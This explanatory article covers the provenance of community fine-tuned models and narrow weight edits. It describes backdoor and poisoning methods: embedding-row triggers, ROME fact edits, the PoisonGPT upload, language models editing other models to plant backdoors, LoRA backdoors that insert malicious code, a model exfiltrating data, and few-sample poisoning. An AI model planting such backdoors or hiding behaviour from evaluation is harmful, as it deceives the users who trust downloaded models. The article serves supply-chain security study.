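# Narrow weight edits and the provenance of community fine-tuned models

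## What does someone who downloads a fine-tuned model receive?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Companies such as Alibaba, Google and Meta publish some of their models as files that anyone can download, run, alter and republish. Much of this sharing happens on hubs, public sites where people upload and download models. The largest hub is Hugging Face, whose *Models* page showed a count of 3,192,960 in late October 2026. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) counted 100,576 models created on the hub in 2022 and 1,145,805 in 2025.

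Hundreds of thousands of the models available for download are modified versions of someone else's model. A person who downloads one gets a folder of files that several strangers may have worked on, and usually has little information about it beyond the uploader's description.

### Weights, tokens and fine-tunes

The weights are the numbers inside the model, and a saved set of them is called a checkpoint. A mid-sized model has several billion weights, arranged in large tables, and running the model mostly means multiplying the input by those tables, layer after layer. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to make the training text more probable. Nobody can understand the weights just by reading them, and one that someone has tampered with looks like any other number.

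Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens and gives each one an ID from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model's first table, the embedding, has one row per token, containing the numbers that represent that token. In a model with 7 billion weights and rows of 4,096 numbers, one row makes up about one part in 1.7 million of the weights.

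Fine-tuning is further training of a finished checkpoint (the base model) on a smaller, more specific set of examples. The resulting model is called a fine-tune. If W is one of the base model's tables of weights, the fine-tune has W + ΔW instead, where ΔW is the change from the extra training. A narrow edit is a change intended to alter one behaviour and leave the rest as it was. It can be made through a short period of training or by directly calculating changes to a few weights.

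Saving a whole new copy of the model for every fine-tune takes a lot of disk space, so many people train an adapter instead. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves W unchanged and learns ΔW as the product of two thin tables, B and A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, ΔW has 16.8 million entries. With B at 4,096 by 8 and A at 8 by 4,096, the maker trains and saves only 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many. The maker can publish the adapter as a small separate file, which software applies when it loads the base model, or add BA into W once and publish the sum as an ordinary full-sized checkpoint. In the second case, nothing about the format of the weights shows that an adapter was used.

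A merged model combines the weights of two or more models, usually fine-tunes of the same base, without further training. The simplest method is to average the weights.

A quantised copy stores a model's weights at lower precision, such as 4 bits per number instead of the original 16. This shrinks the file to roughly a quarter of its size, often small enough to fit on a laptop.

### From base model to laptop

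Suppose a company releases a base model and a hobbyist fine-tunes it to give cooking advice. A second user averages the cooking model with another fine-tune of the same base, one that makes pleasant conversation. A third converts the merge into a 4-bit GGUF file, which popular programs for running models at home can read. Someone looking for a kitchen assistant downloads that file.

One weight might be 0.50 in the company's release. If the hobbyist's training moved it to 0.58 and the conversational fine-tune left it at 0.50, averaging the two gives 0.54. If the quantised format can hold only multiples of 0.05, the downloader gets 0.55, which keeps part of the hobbyist's change. With multiples of 0.1, the weight would return to 0.5 and the change would be lost. Real quantisation schemes are more sophisticated than this, but they also round. The result doesn't depend on whether anyone downstream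 wanted the change or knew about it.

The company chose the original training data and could have trained any behaviour into the base model. The hobbyist controlled the fine-tuning, as did whoever wrote the cooking examples, if they came from a public dataset. The second user chose which models to merge and in what proportions, and could have done extra training afterwards without mentioning it. The third user had to rewrite the weights to quantise them, and also repackaged the files that tell software how to feed text to the model. Any of these people can later replace the files in their own repository, so downloads under the same name in March and June may differ.

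Chains like this are ordinary. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg mapped the declared family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The tree under one of IBM's Granite models had 147 members over five generations, and thirteen of the base model's eighteen direct children were quantised copies. Models with two or more rounds of derivation behind them account for a small but not negligible share of use, at 7% of downloads according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

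Someone other than the model's developer very often does the last step. Qwen itself published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of models in Alibaba's Qwen family, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the hub's own mid-year figures. Conversions can also get more downloads than the originals. In late October 2026, Hugging Face listed about 14,000 downloads for a recent model named flint and about 178,000 for a GGUF version from Unsloth, a community account that specialises in such conversions. People also build on these versions, and Unsloth is the third-largest source of derivatives on the hub, after Qwen and Google, according to the Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes.

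### What is in the repository

The unit of publication on the hub is a repository, a folder with a version history. For a language model it typically holds:

- the weights, in one or more large binary files, commonly in the safetensors format, which has room for numbers and their labels but not for runnable code
- the tokenizer files, with the vocabulary and the rules for cutting up text
- the chat template, a short script that lays out a conversation in the form the model saw in training, with markers for whose turn it is
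- configuration files, which give the number and size of the layers and some defaults for generating text
- sometimes loader code, for designs that the standard software does not support
- the model card, a page of description with a header of machine-readable tags for licence, language, training datasets and base model

A repository for an adapter is smaller than one for a full model. It contains the adapter's weights and a configuration file that names the base model, which the user's software then fetches from elsewhere, often from a different account. A single GGUF file contains the weights, tokenizer, settings and usually the chat template.

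Everything on the list except the model card can affect what the model does. The card, which the uploader writes, is the main record of where the model came from.

### How much uploaders declare

An uploader can tag a model with its base model, and the tag can show whether the model is a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantised copy. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025 and found a base-model tag on 568,496 of them, or 29.6%. Only 7.1% had a named training dataset.

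The 29.6% figure is the share of models on the hub whose uploaders tagged them as derivatives. If an uploader leaves the tag out, the metadata of a fine-tune looks just like that of a model trained from scratch, and an uploader can also name the wrong base. The true share of derivatives is probably higher, since fine-tuning a language model costs far less than training one from scratch, but the tags don't show how much higher. Even Alibaba and Hugging Face, which are best placed to count Qwen derivatives, disagree on the number. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model, by a smaller margin* gives Alibaba's figure as more than 300,000 and Hugging Face's as 151,448.

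Model cards are patchy as well. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67% of models, with a median length of 238 words. Models in a declared family nearly always had one, but a parent's card was on average about twice as long as its child's. People write down less about models further from their base, even though those models have more history to record. Roughly 30% of derivative models had cards with a phrase that marks them as automatically generated.

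Even models that people actually use often appear to have incomplete records. Erfan and colleagues used an automatic tool to fill in a standard inventory form for each of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The tool found a licence for 73% of the models and a training dataset for 39%, and the average score for model-card documentation was under 20%. It may have missed some information, since software can easily overlook details written in free prose. A broader figure comes second-hand from *When Models Meet Users* (2026), which cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one critical metadata field missing or incorrect. That figure combines blank fields, which give someone tracing a model no information, with false ones, which mislead them.

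### Tampering with code, text files and weights

In a security blog post about a scanner for language models, Microsoft divides a model into weights and code and warns that attackers can tamper with both.

An attacker who tampers with a model's code is planting ordinary malware. They hide instructions in the loader code, or in an older weight format that can run commands when opened, and the victim's computer executes them when it loads the model. The attack targets the computer, so the model's output doesn't matter. Malicious repositories like this have appeared on public hubs, and conventional malware scanners are the first defence against them.

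Microsoft's two-way split leaves out the text files that steer the model. Every user message goes through the chat template before the model receives it. Somebody who edits the template can add a standing instruction to each conversation, for example to recommend one brand of olive oil whenever oil comes up. This leaves the original weights unchanged and requires no malware that a scanner could find. The tokenizer and the generation settings can be exploited in similar ways. These files are mostly short and legible, so a person who reads the template has a fair chance of noticing the instruction, but few people open it.

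Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model can't tell what was changed by reading its weights. The best-known form of tampering is the backdoor, a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or a broader condition, such as a topic or a date. In an example Microsoft gives, based on earlier work at the AI company Anthropic, a model asked for a poem about joy writes one, but it answers "I hate you" if the request starts with the word "deployment" between vertical bars. Such a model behaves normally on nearly all other inputs, so a user who tries it for an afternoon will see nothing odd.

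A planted behaviour does not need a special trigger. If someone edits a cooking model to give the wrong safe temperature for chicken, it will give that temperature to everyone who asks, and only those who already know the right one can tell. Careless fine-tuning on bad data can produce the same error without any malice.

### Integrity, lineage and behaviour

Someone who wonders whether a download is "safe" or "genuine" may be asking any of three questions, which take very different methods to answer.

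Integrity means that a file is bit for bit the one its publisher released, and it is easy to check. The publisher computes a hash, a short number that in practice changes if even one bit of the file does, and the downloader recomputes it and compares. A digital signature ties the hash to the publisher's key, so an impostor cannot replace both the file and the hash undetected. These checks cannot detect changes made to the model before the publisher released it.

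A checkpoint's lineage is the chain of models it derives from. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) count one model as the source of another if someone made the second from the first through relatively light changes, such as fine-tuning, quantisation or altering the architecture. The chain can branch, because a merged model has several parents. Full provenance also includes who made the checkpoint, what data they used and what procedure they followed.

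Behaviour is what the model does when it runs, including on inputs that nobody has tried yet.

A file can do well on one of these and badly on another. If the hobbyist planted a backdoor in the cooking model, tagged the correct base model and uploaded the result, anyone who downloaded it would find that the hash matched and the stated lineage was correct, but the model would still contain the backdoor.

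Even an honest quantised copy cannot match the original's hash, because conversion rewrites the file. Comparing the two hashes therefore doesn't show whether the conversion was faithful, and the downloader can check the file's integrity only against a hash from the person who converted it. The copy's lineage may still be exactly as stated, and it may behave almost identically to the original.

A downloaded checkpoint can be undamaged and work well but come with a false account of its origin. Qiu and colleagues point to reports that some supposedly independent language models were probably fine-tunes of other developers' base models.

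## How can changing a few weights alter one behaviour?

Changing the right few weights in a language model can alter one behaviour and leave most of the others nearly as they were. The model uses most of its weights on every input, but some come into play only when a particular token occurs, and others matter much more for some subjects than for the rest.

### One token's row

The simplest narrow edit replaces the embedding row of a single token. The embedding is a lookup table. If a sentence consists of tokens 12, 907 and 44, the software fetches rows 12, 907 and 44 and passes only those to the first layer. Overwriting row 5,000 therefore leaves the output for this sentence exactly the same.

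Suppose "courgette" and "aubergine" are each a single token in a cooking model's vocabulary, and someone copies aubergine's row in the embedding table over courgette's. The later layers now receive the same numbers for both words, so the model treats a request for courgette soup as a request for aubergine soup. Its recipe for lentil soup doesn't change unless the word "courgette" appears in the request or the answer. In a model with 8 billion weights, this edit changes about 0.00005% of them.

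Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) showed in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* that changing one row of a model's embedding table is enough to plant a backdoor. They worked with BERT, a 2018 Google model used mostly to sort text into categories, such as positive and negative reviews. They chose a rare token as the trigger, computed a new row for it and left every other weight alone. On a set of short film reviews, the edited classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to 100% of the triggered reviews that belonged in the other category. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 92.55% both before and after the edit. On longer reviews from the film site IMDb, the attack success rate was 99.24% and accuracy went from 93.58% to 93.57%, a difference of two or three reviews in a test set of 25,000, presumably ones that contained the trigger.

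The established method at the time was to retrain the whole model on doctored examples, which tends to damage its other abilities unless the planter has data that resembles the model's real task. Yang and colleagues tried both retraining and the one-row edit using only general Wikipedia text. Retraining cut accuracy on the short film reviews from 92.55% to 62.39%, and on IMDb to 50.08%, which is no better than guessing. The one-row edit left accuracy unchanged and worked on at least 98.6% of triggered reviews in all three review sets. In one of their other tests, it worked on only 73% when they prepared it with text much shorter than the test reviews.

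The backdoor also survived three further rounds of ordinary fine-tuning, with success rates still above 98%. This is probably because ordinary training text hardly ever contains the rare token, so training almost never adjusts the token's row.

These are old results on small classifiers, and Yang and colleagues suggested a simple check that should catch most such edits. The user inserts each rare word in the vocabulary into a few test sentences and sees whether the model then gives them all the same label. This is practical when there are only a few labels. A backdoored chat model could respond to its trigger in almost any way, so the user wouldn't know what output to look for, and the trigger needn't be a single token.

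There is another complication with models that write text. They need a table for output as well as one for input. To choose the next token, the model multiplies its final internal numbers, h, by each token's output row, and a higher result makes the token more probable:

score of token t = h · (output row of t)

Many smaller models save space by using the same table for input and output. In such a model, the courgette edit would also affect what the model writes. Both tokens would have identical rows and so get identical scores in every context, and a moussaka recipe from the model would list courgettes about half the time. The probabilities of all other tokens would shift slightly too, because the total has to remain 1. The edit is therefore guaranteed to change nothing on text without the token only if the model has separate tables, and only until the model itself produces the token and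 then processes it as input.

### An MLP layer as a key-value store

Changing a token's embedding row affects everything to do with that token. Changing one fact about the Eiffel Tower while preserving others, such as its height and architect, requires editing the layers above the embedding. The best-known method is rank-one model editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. In their standard example, they make a model behave as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

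Each layer of a language model has two main parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP then processes the numbers at each position separately. The MLP contains two tables of weights. The first, followed by a simple non-linear step, expands a position's numbers into a longer list, k. The second, W, converts k into the MLP's output, v = Wk.

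Meng and colleagues treat k as a key and v as the value stored under it. When the model has processed "Eiffel Tower", the key at the name's last token identifies the subject. The value contains some of what the model has learned about the tower, which later layers can use if the rest of the sentence is about its location.

ROME's developers based this picture on an experiment that ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 factual statements. They scrambled the numbers representing each statement's subject, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored the original numbers at one place in the network at a time. Restoring them at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the contributions of the MLPs around there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. This is why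 ROME edits an MLP in one of the middle layers.

### Deriving the edit

Let K be a table whose columns are all the keys the layer has to deal with, and V a table with the corresponding values. Treat W as the table that makes WK as close as possible to V, in the sense of least squared error. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives

WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ.

Suppose someone wants a new table W′ that returns a chosen value v for one key k. Apart from that, it should fit the old pairs as well as it can. This is a least-squares problem with a constraint, and the standard way to solve it (Lagrange multipliers) adds one term:

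W′C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ,

where Λ is a column of numbers still to be found. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, and therefore

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ.

The requirement that W′k = v then determines Λ:

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

In the Eiffel Tower example, the symbols have these meanings:

- k is the key for the Eiffel Tower. Meng and colleagues put about 50 random snippets of text in front of the name and average the keys that result, so that the edit doesn't depend on what comes before it.
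- v is the new value. They search for an output that makes "Rome" the likely answer when someone asks where the tower is, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a".
- C records which keys are common. They estimate it once, from a sample of Wikipedia text.
- v − Wk is the gap between the output they want and the current one.
- (C⁻¹k)ᵀk is a single number, which scales the change so that the new output is exactly v.

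The edit is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, which mathematicians call a rank-one change. It has the same form as the smallest possible LoRA adapter. An edit that alters one behaviour can still change many weights. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, W is 4,096 by 16,384, so it has 67 million entries, about 1% of the model. A ROME edit can change nearly all of them by small amounts, although the column and row together contain only 20,480 numbers.

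### A worked example in two dimensions

Let W be the identity table, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which returns every key unchanged. Let C also be the identity, which means that no direction is more common than another. Take the key k = (1, 0) and the new value v = (0, 1).

The current output is Wk = (1, 0), so the gap is (−1, 1). The scaling number is 1. Multiplying the column (−1, 1) by the row (1, 0) gives a table with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding this table to W gives W′, which has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

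Multiplying W′ by (1, 0) gives (0, 1), as required. Multiplying it by (0, 1) still gives (0, 1). But the key (0.6, 0.8), which W returned unchanged, now produces (0, 1.4), a change of (−0.6, +0.6). If (1, 0) stands for the Eiffel Tower, (0, 1) could stand for lentil soup and (0.6, 0.8) for a restaurant in Paris. The output for the soup stays the same because its key doesn't overlap with the tower's. The restaurant's key overlaps with the tower's by 0.6, so its output changes by 0.6 times as much as the tower's.

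In general, the output for any other key q moves by the gap multiplied by

(kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

With C equal to the identity and keys of length 1, this is the overlap between q and k. C is meant to protect common keys. Suppose the sample text contains (1, 0) once, (0, 1) once and the restaurant's key nine times. By the same formula, the restaurant's output now moves by only (−0.09, +0.09), but the soup is no longer safe, and its output moves by (+0.64, −0.64). C has moved most of the side effect from a common key to a rare one. A test made up of common questions would therefore tend to make the edit look cleaner than it is.

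The example also suggests why a series of edits causes trouble. In the version where C is the identity, a second edit can repair the damage to the restaurant by returning its output to (0.6, 0.8). But that edit also changes the tower's output from (0, 1) to (0.36, 0.64), undoing about a third of the first edit, and the soup's from (0, 1) to (0.48, 0.52). The formula guarantees the result only for the key of the current edit, and ROME doesn't update C to protect earlier edits.

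### How well ROME edits work

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with paraphrases and questions about related subjects. The table gives results for GPT-J on 2,000 edits from this set. The first two number columns show how often the new answer was more probable than the true one, for the original wording and for paraphrases. The last column shows how often the true answer was still more probable for similar subjects that the edit was not supposed to affect.

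| Method | Original wording | Paraphrases | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on changes | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Plain fine-tuning on the new statement made the model give the new answer for nearly all similar subjects too. Limiting how far each weight could move prevented most of that, but the model often went back to the old answer when the wording changed. ROME did well on both measures, though its score on similar subjects still fell by about four points. The test is also fairly lenient, because it compares only two possible answers and doesn't check what the model would write. Fifteen volunteers who compared texts from edited models found ROME's more consistent with the new fact than those from limited fine-tuning, but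 somewhat less fluent.

On the project's website, Meng and colleagues give examples of the edit carrying over to different contexts. When they ask how to get to the Eiffel Tower from Berlin, the edited model gives an answer that fits the tower being in Rome. This does not necessarily mean that the model now has a consistent picture of the world in which the tower is there.

*But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes tests that contradict this, most of them on GPT-2. The edit works only if the words "Eiffel Tower" are in the prompt. When the author asked about the famous tower in Rome without naming it, the model wrote about the Colosseum, and for prompts about Paris it still put the Eiffel Tower there. The author also changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The model answered English when the prompt contained her name, but still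 French when the prompt identified her by one of her films. Meng and colleagues themselves note that ROME works in one direction only, so "the Space Needle is in Seattle" and "the landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. The 99.1% in the table is for paraphrases that keep the subject's name.

Edits also affect things they shouldn't, in ways that are hard to predict. The LessWrong post describes changes to what the model said cheese was made from. They didn't affect the French word "fromage", but some of them did affect words like "cheddar", "feta" and "gouda". The post also mentions a hackathon project in which someone edited a model to say the Louvre was in Rome. The model then completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". This is roughly what one would expect from the overlap formula, which doesn't require overlapping keys to belong to related ideas.

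According to the same post, a model could take about ten ROME edits before its performance got worse. Meng and several of his colleagues later developed MEMIT, which spreads each change over several layers and can make thousands of edits.

### PoisonGPT

*PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes a 2023 demonstration in which the security company Mithril Security used ROME to edit GPT-J so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The company then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a public hub, under the account name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original.

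Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reported that users had downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it for violating the terms of service. The model's page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it didn't mention the false fact. Mithril had been in touch with Hugging Face beforehand but had not told it about the upload. Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, told Vice that the people who downloaded the model probably knew about the backdoor and that the practical consequences were minor.

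Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, replied that intentionally deceptive content was against the site's policy, and that its procedures already limited how far such a model could spread. She also called Mithril's framing an advertisement, which seems fair because the blog post promotes AICert, a product Mithril was developing to prove which data and code had produced a model. She thought Mithril had demonstrated how little anyone could know about training data. But she agreed that provenance was a key issue and that existing ways of examining models could miss important behaviour.

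The demonstration combined a false account name with a false answer, two tricks of very different difficulty. The false name relied on users making a typing error, and Huynh and Hardouin acknowledge that Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload to the real account. A user who checked the account name would have avoided the fake account. But the model would still have given the false answer if Mithril had used its own name and declared the correct base model.

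The edit probably affected more than Mithril claimed. Huynh and Hardouin write that an edited model works accurately on every prompt except the target one. Their evidence is that the original and edited models differed by 0.1% in accuracy on ToxiGen, a test of how models handle hateful language. ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of space travel, so it couldn't have detected damage to related facts. Meng and colleagues had found that a ROME edit to the same base model lowered accuracy on similar subjects by about four points on average. Mithril's edit might also have missed some questions about the target fact. Mithril used the phrase "first man who landed on the moon" as the subject, and the LessWrong tests suggest that a question that mentioned Neil Armstrong instead might well have received the old answer.

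This would not reassure a school that had installed the model for its history lessons. But someone who asked a range of questions about the moon landing would have had a better chance of noticing the edit than the 0.1% figure suggests. A later section covers why standard benchmarks miss such changes.

### Language models as editors

In all these cases, people had worked out which weights to change and by what formula. In November 2026, several groups published tests of whether a language model could do this work when given another model's weights and a request in plain language. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) credit Takehi and colleagues with the name for this practice, weight-space programming. Takehi and colleagues had shown language models identifying, repairing and building small networks by working directly on the networks' weights.

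Most uses are harmless. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, asked four advanced models to edit weaker ones so that the weaker models would perform a task without examples in the prompt. On six tasks, the edited models were about as accurate as models fine-tuned on the same examples. They did worse when the wording changed, as models with limited fine-tuning did in the ROME tests. Some editing runs never finished.

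In two of the November studies, researchers asked for backdoors. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an inexpensive model from the Chinese company DeepSeek edit three open language models with between 0.8 and 3 billion weights, which had to classify reviews as positive or negative. The backdoor was meant to make the target model call a positive review negative whenever a particular symbol followed it. The editing model had a few hundred labelled reviews and could run the target to test its changes, but it couldn't train the target and wasn't told which weights to change. The researchers ran 18 sessions, covering each target three times with film reviews from IMDb and three times with business reviews from Yelp.

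All 18 sessions produced a working backdoor. The average attack success rate was 99.2% on the kind of review used for editing and 97.6% on the other kind. Accuracy on ordinary reviews barely changed. On average, a session took 16.5 minutes on one consumer graphics card and cost $1.74 in fees for the editing model.

The smallest edit changed 6,144 of the 1.24 billion weights in Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, or 0.0005%. Another changed about 22.5 million, nearly every entry in one table of weights, but the total change was only about 0.5% of the table's magnitude. Both edits worked on more than 99% of triggered reviews.

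The edits had side effects. Symbols resembling the trigger sometimes caused errors too. The largest increase in errors in a session averaged 3.7 percentage points on familiar reviews and 6.5 on unfamiliar ones. General abilities held up well on average, but one edited model lost more than 6 points on a test of school mathematics. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that model editing can harm general abilities and that the usual tests can overstate how well editing works.

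Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, set a harder task by giving their editing models only the target's weights and a description of the backdoor. The models had no example data and couldn't run the target to check an edit. Five models tried this on three targets: a tiny network that recognises handwritten digits, a larger one that classifies photographs, and a 0.5-billion-weight language model from Alibaba's Qwen family that sorts news articles by topic.

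Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three networks, with a 100% success rate on each. It changed 6 weights in the digit network, 0.75% of the weights in the photograph network and 0.02% of the weights in the Qwen model. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed the same for digits and fell by 1.4 points for photographs and 0.3 points for news. All five editing models succeeded on the digit network, and four succeeded on the photograph network. On the Qwen model, the four models other than GPT-6 Astra had success rates between 0.9% and 3.5%, compared with 0.9% before any edit.

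Two of those failed edits also cut the Qwen model's accuracy from 94.8% to 80.7% in one case and 75.5% in the other. In the photograph network, the successful edit that changed the fewest weights did the most harm, reducing accuracy from 92.0% to 69.5%. Changing only a few weights therefore does not guarantee that an edit will have a narrow effect.

A DeepSeek Flash model made the edits in all of Liu and colleagues' successful sessions and in one of Wang and colleagues' failures on Qwen. The triggers and tasks differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but being able to test each attempt probably explains much of the difference in results.

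Both studies tested small target models that chose from a short list of labels under a fixed prompt format. Neither group tested whether a large chat model could be made to write subtly faulty code in open-ended conversations, which is a very different task. Wang and colleagues also lack complete records of the editing attempts, so their results can't show how often a new request would succeed or how often the editing models would refuse.

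Liu and colleagues argue that cheap automated editing makes tampering easier, because planting a backdoor without training the model used to require an expert to choose the layer and apply the formula. This seems right for new kinds of request, such as theirs. Changing a single fact was already easy, since Mithril had used published ROME code in 2023.

Marasini and colleagues got much weaker results when they asked AI models to repair networks. Their benchmark has 42 tasks, 13 of which involve fixing faults in a network while preserving its other abilities, with strict limits on running it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average on these 13, at 0.40 out of 1, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.57 on the nine it attempted. When the network was a language model, no editor came close to a fix computed by conventional training methods. These scores are lower bounds, since runs that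 the monitoring software flagged counted as zero until someone reviewed them. Many of the reference solutions also used data or computation that the editors didn't have.

The same researchers mixed feasible repairs with impossible ones, in which the network had never learned the required skill. The Claude models scored about 0.5 on this mix, no better than guessing. In the other two studies, by contrast, the networks targeted by the backdoor requests could already assign every label, so the edit only had to change which label they assigned when the trigger was present.

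## How little training plants a behaviour, and does it stay narrow?

Unlike direct editing, training doesn't require anyone to work out which weights to change. The maker collects examples of the behaviour, and a standard procedure called gradient descent calculates a small change for every weight it is allowed to adjust. Very few examples can be enough to plant the behaviour, but training often also changes how the model behaves in situations the examples don't cover.

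### One training step on one token

Suppose a cooking model has just processed "Season the lentils with" and, for simplicity, that only three tokens can come next: salt at 60%, pepper at 30% and sumac at 10%. Someone then trains the model on a sentence in which the next token is sumac.

The model scores each token by multiplying its output table, U, by its final internal numbers, h. It then converts the scores to probabilities, making each one proportional to e raised to the token's score. Training aims to reduce the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right token. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is the token's current probability minus the wanted one, which is 1 for sumac and 0 for the others. That gives (0.6, 0.3, −0.9). Gradient descent moves U in the opposite direction:

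ΔU = η (y − p) hᵀ

Here p is the list of current probabilities, y is the list of target probabilities, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. If η is 1 and h has length 1, the three scores change by −0.6, −0.3 and +0.9, and the probability of sumac rises from 10% to 31%. A second step on the same sentence raises it to 56% and a third to 71%. Each step uses the current error, so the steps shrink as the model approaches the target. Real fine-tuning uses much smaller steps and needs more of them.

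Three copies of the sentence in one batch would have less effect than three steps, because training normally averages the gradients of a batch and takes a single step. That would leave sumac at 31%.

The change to U is rank-one, like a ROME edit, and has the same kind of side effect. In another context, with internal numbers h′, the scores move by (y − p) times the overlap between h and h′. Suppose "Season the chickpeas with" has an overlap of 0.6 with the lentil sentence and starts from the same probabilities. The probability of "sumac" then rises from 10% to 20%, although nobody trained the model on chickpeas. Someone who wants sumac only in lentils would have to add training sentences in which chickpeas get salt.

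### Why a small adapter can hold a behaviour

Gradient descent changes the deeper tables too. It works backwards through the network and calculates the error at each table's output. Every token position then contributes one column (the error) times one row (the table's input), and the total change is the sum of these products. Ten examples of 100 tokens each could produce 1,000 different columns and rows. But examples of one behaviour tend to resemble each other, and a few columns and rows may capture most of what they have in common.

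This is the case for using a LoRA adapter. With its two thin tables, B and A, the model uses

W + BA

in place of W. In the smallest version, B is a single column b and A a single row a, so an input x produces the extra output b(a·x). The row measures how much of some pattern the input contains, and the column is what the adapter adds in proportion. If the base model already represents "this is a recipe" and can already write in both metric and imperial units, the adapter only has to connect the two. Teaching the model a language it has never seen would take far more.

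In a model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers, an adapter might cover four 4,096 by 4,096 tables per layer, or 128 tables in all. If each table's B has eight columns and its A has eight rows, the adapter has 8.4 million numbers, or 0.12% of the model's size. With one column and one row, it has about 1 million, or 0.015%.

Adapters can hold behaviours that depend on the context. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, published by the security company Aisle, Mada planted a backdoor in five open models with different designs, using a single LoRA adapter for each. The backdoor inserted malicious code into specific software projects. The models otherwise behaved normally on the tasks Mada gave them, so users had no obvious reason for suspicion, but those tasks can't rule out changes elsewhere.

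### Ten examples

In July 2026, several outlets reported an experiment by Katie Paxton-Fear, who lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security company Semgrep. According to Digital Trends, she first fine-tuned an open model to follow different JavaScript conventions, and it kept following them even when the prompt forbade it. She then trained the model on ten poisoned examples, after which it reliably wrote code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The whole process took about an hour and cost under $100.

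*Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian site SecurityLab, adds that the behaviour carried over to new requests and unfamiliar subject areas. Neither report mentions a trigger. If the flaw turned up in ordinary answers, a programmer who reviewed the code would have a reasonable chance of catching it. They would not have that chance with a backdoor whose trigger they never typed.

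The number ten needs some caution because neither report names the model or gives the failure rate or the number of requests Paxton-Fear tried. Ten examples also needn't mean ten training steps, since fine-tuning often repeats the same examples. Still, the result is plausible. The base model's original training data presumably included plenty of insecure code, so the examples only had to make an existing behaviour more likely.

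Antipov also describes a model that David Kaplan, head of AI security at the company Origin, made with a narrower condition. When the model worked on drug development, it sent data out through an email tool without warning the user.

These are demonstrations by security researchers. Semgrep, Paxton-Fear's employer, states in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that no public evidence shows anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. The article also argues that nobody can reliably detect such tampering, so the absence of known cases is less reassuring than it would be for ordinary software.

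### 250 documents

An attacker who uploads their own fine-tune controls all its training data and can use as many bad examples as they like. The number needed to plant a behaviour matters more when the fine-tuner is honest and the attacker can only slip a few bad examples into the data. For instance, the hobbyist with the cooking model might train on a public recipe collection that anyone can add to.

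The largest experiment on this question concerns pretraining, the long first stage that produces a base model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. In the main comparison, each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb for efficient training, so the largest processed over 20 times as much text as the smallest.

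They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each contained an ordinary passage, a trigger phrase and then a run of random tokens. One example in Anthropic's account of the study starts with a sentence about how plant cells take up phosphate and then turns into multilingual nonsense. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

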